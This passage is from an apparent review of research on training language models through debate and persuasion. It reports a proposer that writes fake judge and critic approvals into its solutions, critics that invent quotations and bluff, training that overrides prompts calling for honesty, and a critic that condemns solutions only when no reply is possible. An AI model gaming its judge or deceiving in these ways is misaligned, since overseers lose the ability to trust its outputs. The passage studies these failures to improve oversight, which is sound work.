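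Arnesen and colleagues also retrained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, because its stated probabilities were overconfident and it was too ready to believe a lone consultant. It sided with the consultant 72% of the time, even though half of the consultants were defending a wrong answer. The retraining used the verdicts of human judges, roughly 10% of which were mistaken.

They then generated material for the main stage of training, using what they call branching rollouts:

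1. They choose a question and make one of its two sides the target.
2. The model writes two opening speeches for the target side and one for the opponent.
3. Each of the two openings continues as a separate debate, and in each the model writes two replies for the target side and one for the opponent.
4. The judge reads the four finished transcripts and gives its confidence in the target side for each.
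5. A reply's reward is the confidence in the one transcript that contains it. An opening's reward is the average over its two transcripts.

In an invented example, opening X leads to confidences of 0.70 and 0.50, and opening Y leads to 0.45 and 0.35. X gets a reward of 0.60 and Y gets 0.40. The tree gives three pairs of speeches to compare: the two openings, the two replies that follow X, and the two replies that follow Y. Both speeches in each pair defend the same side.

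### The modified DPO loss

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a way to train a language model on such pairs. In its standard form, someone labels one text in each pair as better, and training makes that text more likely relative to the other. A narrow win counts as much as a landslide. Arnesen and colleagues had the judge's exact confidence and wanted to use it, so they set a target for how strongly the model should prefer one speech to the other:

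P(y₀ ≻ y₁) = σ(γr(y₀) − γr(y₁))

The model's own preference comes from how far training has moved it:

P_θ(y₀ ≻ y₁) = σ(β[log(π_θ(y₀|x)/π_ref(y₀|x)) − log(π_θ(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x))])

Training then minimizes

loss = H(P, P_θ) + α × (imitation loss on y_w)

The symbols mean the following:

- *x* is the prompt, which contains the story, the question, the assigned side and any earlier speeches.
- *y₀* and *y₁* are the two speeches, and *y_w* is the one with the higher reward.
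- *r(y)* is the reward of a speech, which is the judge's expected confidence in the side it defends.
- *σ* is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns any number into a probability.
- *γ* sets how sharply a difference in reward becomes a preference. It was 7 for debaters and 10 for consultants.
- *π_θ(y|x)* is the probability that the model in training, with weights *θ*, writes *y* in response to *x*.
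- *π_ref(y|x)* is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage.
- *β*, set at 0.5, controls how far the model may move from the reference. A higher value means a smaller move.
- *H* is cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch that is lowest when the model's preference equals the target.
- *α*, set at 0.005, is the weight on a small extra push to imitate the better speech.

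The last term in the published formula is απ_θ(y_w). Minimizing this term as written would make the better speech less likely, so it presumably stands for the usual imitation loss, −log π_θ(y_w|x), which fits how Arnesen and colleagues describe it in words.

In the invented example, the target preference for X over Y is σ(7 × 0.20), or 0.80. The two replies after Y are 0.10 apart, so their target is σ(7 × 0.10), or 0.67. In standard DPO, the target would be 1 in both cases. To reach the target for X and Y exactly, the difference in square brackets has to equal 7 × 0.20/0.5 = 2.8. The ratio of the model's probability of writing X to its probability of writing Y would then be e^2.8, or about 16, times the ratio in the reference model. For the two replies, the factor is about 4.

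Arnesen and colleagues also tried the log odds as the reward, the same quantity Radhakrishnan used. This reward differs most from plain confidence when the judge is already close to certain. In log odds, moving the judge from 95% to 99% is worth 1.65, and moving it from 50% to 75% is worth 1.10. In plain confidence, the second move is worth about six times as much as the first. The debater trained on log odds won 42% of its debates against the one trained on plain confidence. Both beat a debater trained with standard DPO.

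Each of the two training rounds added 7,512 pairs, six for each of 1,252 questions. Each side of a question was the target in some of its pairs.

### More wins and slightly better verdicts

After supervised fine-tuning alone, the debater won 31% of its debates against the other training checkpoints (saved versions of the model). After the full training, it won 67%. The fully trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version with only supervised fine-tuning, almost exactly what the Elo formula predicts from the other two win rates.

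The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when copies of the fully trained debater argued both sides than when copies of the fine-tuned one did, a difference of about 17 of the 433 test questions. The gain was small, but Arnesen and colleagues found it highly significant, and it came even though the debater's reward never depended on the correct answer. Radhakrishnan had looked for this result and not found it.

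Consultants trained in the same way also learned to win. The judge accepted the first version's assigned answer 36% of the time and the last version's about half the time. But the judge's accuracy showed no consistent change as the consultants improved.

To find out why debate did better, Arnesen and colleagues added two versions of consultancy that show the judge both sides:

| Protocol | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
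|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, read separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, each written without sight of the other | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, with a chance to reply | 77% |

These are averages over all the training checkpoints. Of the 9-point gap between single consultancy and debate, 4 points come from hearing a case for each side and 3 from reading the two cases next to each other. That leaves 2 points for anything specific to debate. Those 2 may have little to do with the debaters' replies, because verdicts were as accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody can reply, as after two-turn debates.

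The one-turn experiments also isolate the effect of the training. With a single turn, the judge in either a debate or a double consultancy reads two speeches by writers who have not seen each other's work. The models differ only in what they were rewarded for. Early in training, the judge was equally accurate with both. In the second half of training, it was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was significant for all but the last consultancy checkpoint. Training against an opponent therefore seems to have produced more informative speeches, even though the opponent's rebuttals did not help the judge much.

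That is a partial success for the 2018 proposal, in which Irving and colleagues expected debate to work because each side would expose the other's errors. One published transcript suggests why the replies helped so little. The question is what a man wanted to ask his girlfriend, and the fully trained Debater A defends what looks like the correct answer, that he wanted her to live with him for a while. In its opening speech, Debater A twice says that a quotation from Debater B is not in the text, although it has not yet seen anything Debater B wrote. In its second speech, it repeats the accusation and gives what it calls the actual wording, which is identical to Debater B's quotation. This is only one debate, but Arnesen and colleagues picked their two sample questions at random. On the same question, the version without DPO training made no such accusation.

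### Evidence or tricks?

A model can raise its win rate by arguing better or by learning the judge's weaknesses. Arnesen and colleagues looked for signs of each.

The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the fine-tuned version did. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, a barely significant drop, and 98% of what the final consultant quoted in its second speech repeated quotes from its first. At Anthropic, the amount of quotation had stayed roughly constant during training, so self-play does not inevitably increase quoting.

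The second check used a different judge, GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task. The win rates from the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned habits that worked on one particular judge, while what the debaters had learned worked more broadly. OpenAI made both judges, though, so a weakness they share would also produce a high correlation.

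The contrast between debate and consultancy may depend on the set-up. In Arnesen's *NYU Debate Training Update* (2024), a preliminary report on one-turn debates with older models, judge accuracy rose with the debaters' skill, but it also rose in the consultancy conditions. In the final study's one-turn experiments, judge accuracy again trended upward for consultants, though the trend was too noisy to be significant. The evidence that debate training improves judge accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that consultancy training fails to improve it.

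### Did anyone ask the debater?

Radhakrishnan reported Elo ratings, the accuracy of the two judges, and an informal reading of about 30 debates, but no test of the trained debater's own answers. The blind judge answered questions directly, but it was not a debater and had not read the passage.

An audience member raised this indirectly by asking Bowman why the method makes a model defend something it does not believe, when a scientist and a reviewer manage without that. Bowman replied that researchers should not assume the side a model says it would choose is the one the evidence best supports, and compared the situation to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect. That is a reasonable argument for not relying on the debater's own answer, but the answer is still of interest. Bowman said in reply to another question that there are ways to use the debaters on their own to answer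 questions, and that these should work just as well as a debate once training has fully converged. Neither study tested that prediction.

In the NYU group's preliminary report, Arnesen notes that a researcher who hopes debate will make models honest might want to know whether a debate-trained model picks the right answer when it can choose its side, or whether it keeps some internal representation of the truth. The group instead studied three questions about how useful debates are to a judge. The report also argues that training should favour truthful output, because the speeches a judge rewards most should be the ones that defend the correct side. However, a model assigned the wrong side cannot switch to the correct one, so it can only learn to make the best case for the side it has.

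In the final study, Arnesen and colleagues came close to asking a debater directly which answer was correct. To sort the questions by difficulty, they had it choose which of the two answers to defend, and it chose the correct one 66% of the time. They tested the version that had finished supervised fine-tuning but had not begun DPO. They do not report repeating the test on any later checkpoint or on the original Llama, so we can't tell from it what either stage of training changed. A model might also pick the side that is easier to argue, and Arnesen and colleagues point out that they had trained it to defend given answers, not to choose between them.

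The result is still informative when set beside the judge's verdicts:

| Protocol | Judge accuracy where the debater chose correctly | Judge accuracy where it chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The judge was right in 77% of debates, compared with 66% for the debater's own choices, although only the debater had read the story. Even when the debater would have chosen the wrong answer, the judge was still right about two thirds of the time, so judge accuracy was a poor guide to what this debater would have chosen. The judge probably did better because it was a far more capable model and could make better use of the quoted passages.

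Julian Michael, a co-author, said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the studies had shown that the supervisor can become more accurate, while the goal was to train models that are more accurate themselves. To address this, Kenton and colleagues dropped the assigned sides in their 2026 study of debate training and measured proposal accuracy.

### What training on both sides might do

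Since neither study measured the effect of this training on direct answers, the most anyone can do is reason about it.

Both groups trained the model on both sides of every question, which should limit one kind of damage. If defending answer A makes the model slightly more inclined to give A when someone simply asks, defending B should make it slightly more inclined to give B, and the two effects cancel if they are equal. But some habits help on either side, such as sounding certain or leaving out the best evidence for the other answer. Arguing each side can reinforce these habits, so the effects add up, and balanced assignment does not keep the model from becoming overconfident or less candid.

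The details of the NYU method make the cancellation more plausible. Both speeches in a training pair defend the same side, so DPO only compares ways of arguing for that side and never treats arguing for A as better than arguing for B. The Anthropic reward should not, on average, push the model toward the answer the judge picked either, even though reinforcing the winning argument and discouraging the losing one both seem to do that. If every argument the model might write for the factory earned the same reward, training would not favor any of them. The model learns from the difference between stronger and weaker cases for the factory, and the answer is the factory in both.

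Supervised fine-tuning is different because the model imitates speeches for both sides. Suppose a model would answer a question correctly with a probability of 0.9, and suppose each speech affects its direct answers as if it were an example of how to answer. Each example pushes the model in proportion to how improbable its answer was. A speech for the right answer pushes the model toward that answer by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and a speech for the wrong answer pushes it away by 0.9. These pushes balance only when the model gives each answer half the time, so training that favours neither answer could make the model less likely to give the correct one. The prompt counteracts this by naming the assigned side, which lets the model learn to defend that side without changing its direct answers. How well a model with 8 billion parameters separates assigned arguments from direct answers is an empirical question.

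The training could also help. A debater that learns to find the relevant passage in a long story might use the same skill when it answers a question directly. Correct answers usually have better supporting passages, so the benefit would not cancel out between the two sides.

This training seems most likely to weaken candour. Conceding a point or admitting that the story is ambiguous usually lowers the judge's confidence in the debater's side, whichever side that is. If a speech in the NYU training contained a false accusation and the judge believed it, the training favoured that speech over the other in its pair. The judge could check quotations but not most other claims about the story. It is unknown whether debaters carry habits like these into a conversation with no opponent and no assigned side.

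Arnesen and colleagues could have tested this with little extra work by giving every checkpoint the story and the 433 test questions without assigning it a side. If the pushes toward each answer cancel out and nothing else carries over, accuracy should stay near its starting level. Accuracy should move toward 50% if the model has learned to treat the two answers as interchangeable, and rise if better use of evidence carries over. If the model has become less candid, accuracy might not change, and the effect would show up only in how certain the model sounds about the answers it gets wrong.

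## Debaters trained to propose and criticize answers

By 2026, researchers were training debaters that choose their own answers. One model proposes a solution, a copy of that model criticizes it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Arnesen and colleagues had told their debaters which answer to defend, so training rewarded them only for how well they argued. When the model proposes its own answer, training can also reward it for changing that answer.

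### Rewards from eight votes

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most detailed study of this design in August 2026. Many tasks have no answer key, so developers train one model using another model's verdicts as rewards, a method known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. This training tends to end in judge exploitation, and Kenton and colleagues asked whether an opponent who points out flaws would prevent it.

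The mathematics problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Each problem had a reference answer, which the debate training did not use. The debater was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and its weights stayed fixed. On its own, the judge solved about 66% of the problems. The debater started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

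A debate works as follows:

1. The proposer reasons in private and then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. If *r* is the share of the eight votes that go to the proposer, the proposer's reward is *r* and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*.

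If six of the eight votes favor the proposer, the proposer gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. One model plays both roles under different prompts, so both rewards train the same weights.

For each training problem, the algorithm picks one of the turns at random and has the model write several versions of it. The debate continues from each version to a separate verdict, and training updates the model's weights using only these versions. Suppose the algorithm picks the critic's turn, and three critiques of one solution leave the proposer with six, four and eight votes. The critic's rewards are 0.25, 0.5 and 0, so training makes critiques like the second one more likely.

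The rule is the same whether the solution is right or wrong. Suppose the solution is correct and the critic admits this in the third critique. The admission earns 0, while a false objection earns 0.125 if it wins a single vote. A false objection that convinces nobody also earns 0, so the critic does no worse by bluffing than by admitting the solution is correct. The proposer does take a risk by giving a wrong answer, because its opponent has a strong incentive to find the error.

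Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other kinds of training. In the baseline, the judge saw the proposer's solution without a critique. In training with verified rewards, a program instead of the judge checked the final answer against the reference answer. This shows roughly how much the model could learn from a perfect judge.

After training, only the proposer's first response matters. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated defense attorney and accept that it may lie. They would still say the debate was working correctly as long as the proposer's first answer was correct and well-intentioned.

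### Measuring whether the judge is still reliable

Plain accuracy flatters a judge that accepts almost everything, so Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient instead:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and FN is the number of correct solutions it rejects. TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

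In a hypothetical set of 100 solutions, 70 are correct. Early in training, the judge accepts 65 of the correct solutions and 20 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.34. Later, the proposer has learned to sound more convincing, and the judge accepts all 70 correct solutions and 28 of the wrong ones. The proposer's average reward has risen from 0.85 to 0.98, although it produces no more correct solutions than before. The judge's accuracy has fallen only from 75% to 72%, but its MCC has dropped to 0.22.

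In the baseline, the proposer's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the proposer's accuracy rose, then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling.

In the baseline, the proposer learned to write fake verdicts into its own solutions. It impersonated the judge or the critic in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

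In one published problem, letters numbered 1 to 9 arrive one at a time on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary types from the top whenever there is time. A colleague learns only that the secretary typed letter 8 before lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might remain and that letter 9 would always come first, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. It then added approving comments from an imaginary critic and judge, and the real judge accepted the answer. But letter 9 might arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary might have typed it already. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are therefore *k* + 2 possible orders instead of one, and the correct total is 704.

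Training on a fifth of the problems made such exploitation appear sooner, and skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge may have the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific to the problem.

### Where the 45% comes from

At its best point in training, the proposer was correct on 74.74% of validation problems (problems kept out of training) with debate and on 72.63% without a critic. Verified rewards reached 77.30%. The share of the gap that debate closed is therefore:

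(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The gain is only about two points, which is less impressive than the percentage sounds, and the percentage is uncertain. Kenton and colleagues ran debate training four times and the baseline three times, but they trained with verified rewards only once. If the true peak for verified rewards were at the lower end of its 95% interval, 75.85%, the same two points would close about 66% of the gap. They calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident, because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent when they tend to succeed or fail together.

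Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so can't tell when to stop the baseline training. Stopping debate training late did little harm. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the proposer and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable.

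Kenton and colleagues tested whether training had settled by matching saved versions of each player against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. They did this because the win rate could also be stable if both players were improving at the same pace. The critic seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training, and the proposer about 40% of the way through. Kenton and colleagues do not know why accuracy levelled off below the result for verified rewards.

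Other ways of helping the judge failed. Showing it two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster exploitation, and making the proposer number its steps lowered the peak. In preliminary runs, debate with a critic with fixed weights did no better than the baseline. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. In the nested best-of-N experiments, by contrast, adding a critic helped, but selecting its strongest critiques made little reliable difference.

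### Word limits and vanishing concessions

Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critic's critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long answers. Accuracy then collapsed, they explain in their post. They set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and subtracted a penalty from the reward when a critique went over. The limits did not apply to the critic's private reasoning.

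The limits may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Debate is therefore not enough on its own to remove the problem, and the word limit fixes only a weakness the researchers happened to notice. Debaters might still be able to exploit other weaknesses in a judge within 100 words.

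Some debates worked as intended. In one, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression and assumed that a quantity could reach the lower bound set by one necessary condition. The critic pointed out that no three positive numbers produce that value, and the judge correctly rejected the answer. In another, the proposer correctly found both solutions to a problem about a geometric sequence. The critic claimed that the answer's treatment of a special case was contradictory, but the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

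Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. Instead, it mostly pointed to steps the proposer had skipped or complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers were real or complex. These complaints sometimes won a vote or two but seldom a majority. With a limit of 150 words, the critic also used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate.

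The critic became more dishonest when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve a problem itself. The judge was then easily swayed, and the critic relied mainly on bluffs. The critic routinely made up quotations from the proposer's solution and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. When its objections were valid, they were almost always about copying errors.

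This judge's verdicts were more reliable when it saw a critique as well as the solution, and more reliable still when a third turn let the proposer reply to the critique. The proposer's accuracy rose in the same order, and with three turns it nearly matched the accuracy of a two-turn debate before the normal judge. The reply had made no difference with the normal judge. However, the proposer also resorted to capital letters and accusations in its replies.

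These bluffs are easy to miss in the main results because the critic's statements do not count toward accuracy. The proposer's accuracy can rise even while the critic invents evidence. Verified quotations, like those in Khan and colleagues' reading task, would have exposed some of the bluffs.

### Instructions that training overrode

The critic stopped conceding even though its prompt called for concessions in three of the four main debate runs. In those three, the prompt described the critic as an "Honest Broker" with a primary duty to the truth, instructed it to confirm correct solutions, and said that misleading the judge would be a failure in its role. The fourth run used a prompt that matched the reward. It instructed the critic to present the strongest evidence against the solution and, if it found no error, to direct the judge to the part most worth checking instead of conceding.

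In the study by Kenton and colleagues, training with either prompt produced the same adversarial behavior, because honestly confirming a correct solution earns almost no reward. Training can override the instruction in the prompt by reinforcing responses that disregard it.

They then did the reverse and told the proposer to deceive the judge with a convincing solution whose final answer was wrong. The prompt suggested solving the problem correctly in private and then adding a subtle mistake. At first the model complied, sometimes clumsily. In one case it examined five possibilities, found that none of them worked, and gave 1024 as its answer anyway. Sometimes it revealed the deception by mentioning in the solution that it was supposed to be wrong.

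During training, the proposer learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and its accuracy peaked near the level it reached with the ordinary prompt. Kenton and colleagues think this happened because correct solutions were an easier way to win the judge's votes. Accuracy also recovered in the baseline, which had no critic, so debate did not cause the model to disobey the prompt. The critic did keep the judge more reliable afterwards.

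The critic's deceptive instructions had a different outcome. Kenton and colleagues told it to always aim for the wrong verdict by defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones. The reward discourages defending wrong solutions, because helping the proposer loses the critic votes, but it encourages attacking correct ones. With the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept accepting them as real. The proposer's accuracy still improved about as much as it did against a critic with the normal prompt.

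Across these experiments, the reward overrode the prompt whenever the two conflicted, whether the prompt asked for honesty or deception. The proposer became more truthful because true answers usually won, while the critic became less truthful because concessions always lost. Kenton and colleagues say this was a mild test of misalignment because a prompt is easier to override than a tendency the model has already learned. They leave learned misalignment to later work.

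### A critic that turned on correct answers

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent study with a similar design, which found a larger conflict between the proposer's accuracy and the judge's reliability. The study used Qwen3-30B, an open model, as the debater and a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge. The problems came from MATH, a standard set of competition questions. In the longer format, the proposer answered the critique and the critic then gave the final reply.

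Proposal accuracy rose during training in every condition. With the weaker judge, debate did better than training the proposer against the judge alone, but worse than training with verified rewards. When the judge was a copy of the debater's original model, the conditions were hard to tell apart. The results come from a single random seed, so differences between the conditions may partly reflect chance.

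The judge became much less reliable. After about 50 steps in the longer format, it rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. The critic also learned to call a solution correct in its first critique and then condemn it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond. The same thing happened more slowly with the stronger judge.

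The proposer probably kept improving, even though the judge rejected so many correct answers, because the algorithm compared each solution with the model's other attempts at the same problem and reinforced those that scored above their average. For example, if the critic's attacks lower a correct solution's score from 0.9 to 0.3 and a wrong one's from 0.7 to 0.1, the difference is still 0.2, so training favors the correct solution as strongly as before. This preference would disappear only if the attacks left both with the same score.

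Proposal accuracy can therefore improve even when the judge's verdicts have become unreliable. If the trained critic and judge are later used to check answers, they may be much worse at it than the proposer's progress suggests.

Several differences between the two studies might explain why the judge remained more reliable at Google DeepMind. Kenton and colleagues limited the critic's length, used a stronger judge, and gave the critic no second turn in their main experiment. They also note that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems, and think this is why the other researchers restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens. Carro and colleagues, who review both studies, consider debate promising for training but describe judge exploitation as unsolved.

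### A failed attempt with a small model

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, reach a far more pessimistic conclusion. They tested prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025 as an answer to obfuscated arguments. It works as follows:

1. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims.
2. An estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
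3. The prover picks a claim whose probability it considers badly wrong and breaks that claim down in turn.
4. When a claim is simple enough, a trusted checker decides whether it is true.

Guan and Hou applied this to the same kind of reading questions that Khan and colleagues used. The prover and the estimator both started from Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, and larger commercial models acted as the checker. The estimator's penalty on each claim was (*y* − *p*)², where *p* is the probability it gave and *y* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An estimator that always answers 0.5 therefore has a penalty of 0.25 on every claim. The prover was rewarded for claims that the estimator misjudged and for breakdowns that led to correct final answers.

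Neither player learned much. The estimator's penalties fluctuated without steadily declining, and its accuracy stayed near 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a published debate from a 3-billion-parameter version, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator's probabilities in that debate stayed close to 0.5, even though it could read the passage.

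From this, Guan and Hou infer a general mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn through reinforcement learning. They argue that the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale. Such a mismatch is possible because a proof that honest play is the best strategy doesn't guarantee that training will find it. If a model can't yet write sensible breakdowns, it may never produce the behavior the reward is meant to reinforce.

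But Guan and Hou's own measurements make the broad conclusion hard to support. They tracked how far training had moved the prover from its original version, and the distance stayed almost flat. They acknowledge that a prover with frozen weights would probably have behaved about the same. Because the prover barely changed, the experiment can't show where the protocol's incentives lead. The prover also had little opportunity to change, since training lasted at most 100 rounds and updated it only every fifth round, which allows about 20 updates.

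Guan and Hou also ran the experiment with models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters and saw similar noise, which is some evidence that a slightly larger model would not have been enough. However, the 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 rounds, and they list limited computing power, small models and shallow debates among the likely causes of failure. They did not test hidden flaws, the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

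The experiment supports only the conclusion that this training set-up did not work for small models that struggled with the task from the start. It leaves open whether prover-estimator debate would fail with a capable model. The Google DeepMind results don't answer that question either, because they concern a simpler protocol, but they show that reinforcement learning can change both players in a debate when the model is capable enough to debate.

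### Is a proposal the model's own view?

Proposal accuracy comes closer to measuring a model's position outside the debate than any measure used with assigned sides. The model picks the answer itself, and a developer would later deploy it to give answers of this kind. Training to convince a judge can make these answers more or less accurate. Debate training raised the proposal accuracy of Google DeepMind's debater from below 66% to almost 75%, so it changed many of the proposals, on balance for the better. Without a critic, continued training made proposals less accurate as their reward rose.

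Kenton and colleagues tell the proposer that it must convince a judge who may be less capable, that an opponent will look for any possible error, and that it should make its reasoning easy to follow so that it can win and earn its reward. A user who simply asks for the answer to a problem gives none of these instructions. The model might give the same answer without them, but the reported accuracy was measured in the debate game, so it doesn't show how the model would answer that user.

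A model trained to debate could answer more or less accurately in a debate than in ordinary conversation. It might propose a simple wrong solution in a debate because the correct one is long and hard to explain to the judge, yet answer correctly when asked directly. Or it might have learned to be careful only when it expects an opponent, and make more mistakes in ordinary conversation. The difference may be small in mathematics, where a problem usually has one correct answer that is relatively easy to check. It could be much larger on policy or ethics questions, where the answer that is easiest to defend may not be the one the model would otherwise give. To measure the difference, researchers would have to ask the same questions with and without the debate prompt.

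Proposal accuracy does not show what the critic would answer if asked directly. A critic that attacks a correct solution may have made an honest mistake, or it may recognize that the solution is correct and attack it for the reward. Fabricated quotations suggest that some attacks were more than honest mistakes, but they do not show what the model would say about the solution in a new conversation. Elasky and colleagues did have verdicts that their untrained critics gave before the speeches.

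In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the proposer fixed and used the correct answers to train a separate critic, rewarding it for saying truthfully whether each solution was right. The critic learned to do this reasonably well, which shows that a model of this kind can learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, so lack of ability may not explain the false attacks. But this critic had never trained to win debates. To learn how debate training affects a critic's judgment, researchers would still have to give the debate-trained model a solution in a fresh conversation, ask whether it is correct, and compare its reply with the critique it wrote.

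The researchers rewarded another critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, but it improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy or too hard to change for honest arguments to be rewarded consistently. Training an honest critic might therefore require a better judge as well as a better reward.

The critic and the proposer share weights, so developers who discard the critic's text after training still keep the model that learned to write it. Kenton and colleagues argue that debate's main benefit for safety is preventing small, rewarded forms of cheating from growing into a general tendency to misbehave. The same concern applies to a critic rewarded for invented quotations. Because the prompt always names the critic's role, the model might confine this behavior to that role, but some of it might carry over to ordinary answers.

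Comparing the two critic prompts is one way to investigate this. A critic prompted to attack is following instructions, much like the models that Betley and colleagues trained on openly requested insecure code, which did not become harmful more widely. But a critic prompted to be honest has to learn to disobey its prompt. This second kind of training seems more likely to make a model dishonest elsewhere, even though both kinds produced the same behavior in debates. Nobody has yet compared the two models' answers to ordinary questions.

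Both groups leave honesty and deception to later work. Kenton and colleagues name deception, persuasion, scheming and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) among the behaviors that future debate studies should examine. The concurrent study's researchers would have preferred to measure honesty or truthfulness, but chose proposal accuracy because it was easier to define and score.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training in a cooperative form of debate improves the answers a model gives on its own. During training, a model solved a problem several times, then considered two of its solutions and gave a final answer. The reward depended only on whether the answers were correct, so the model had no judge to persuade and no reason to defend a mistake. The trained models then solved mathematics problems without debate. The best version of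 Qwen3-8B averaged 56.3%, compared with 52.7% for the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers. The gains were smaller for two smaller models, and one variant of the method slightly lowered the average for Qwen3-4B. These results show that practice at weighing conflicting solutions can improve a model's direct answers, but the study did not test models rewarded for persuading a judge.

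## Models optimized to change an audience's opinion

Other researchers have optimized models to persuade an audience, and they measure success by how far the audience's opinions move. Unlike debaters, these models face no opponent who can point out their mistakes.

### Talking politics with 42,357 people

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest experiments of this kind, which *Science* published in December 2025. Between December 2024 and May 2025, adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The discussions covered 707 statements on subjects such as healthcare, immigration and taxation, with a balance of liberal and conservative positions. The three studies had 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different people.

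Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 and explained their rating. They then talked with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statement again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Researchers randomly assigned each participant to a model and a persuasion strategy, or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Differences between the groups should therefore reflect the conversations and not who was in each group.

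Talking with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points more than reading a 200-word message it had written, which moved opinion by 6.1 points. When the researchers contacted participants from the first study again a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. The first study used only models that had not been specially trained or selected for persuasion, so the follow-up does not show whether the extra effect of optimization lasts as long.

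### Imitating good conversations or choosing good replies

Hackenburg and colleagues used data from the first study to make models more persuasive in two ways. They used supervised fine-tuning to train a model to imitate 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations. They also trained a copy of GPT-4o as a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict, from any point in a conversation, how much the person's opinion would change. At each turn, the reward model chose one of 12 candidate replies in the second study and one of 20 in the third.

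The researchers tried a reward model and fine-tuning, separately and together, on a small and a large version of the open model Llama 3.1. Without either method, these models moved opinion by 7.3 points on average. The reward model added 2.32 points. Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. Neither method clearly changed the other's effect.

The failure of fine-tuning is surprising, since the model was copying conversations that had worked. One possible reason is that some of those conversations succeeded by luck. Some participants are easy to persuade, so mediocre conversations with them could end up in the training set. A reward model can average out some of this luck because it learns from many conversations which kinds of reply tend to come before a change of opinion.

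Hackenburg and colleagues report in the preprint that selection raised the effect of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. People without much computing power could therefore build a strong persuader from a model that lacks the safeguards of commercial ones.

The reward model improved commercial models less, which already moved opinion by 9.8 points on average. It had no detectable effect on them in the second study (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third, for a weighted average of 0.63. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies were too similar. If all 12 replies are about equally persuasive, choosing the best one adds almost nothing, even with a perfect reward model.

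### More facts and more false ones

Supplying plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight persuasion strategies. Models told to do this moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Tailoring the conversation to the participant's views and background added only 0.43 points.

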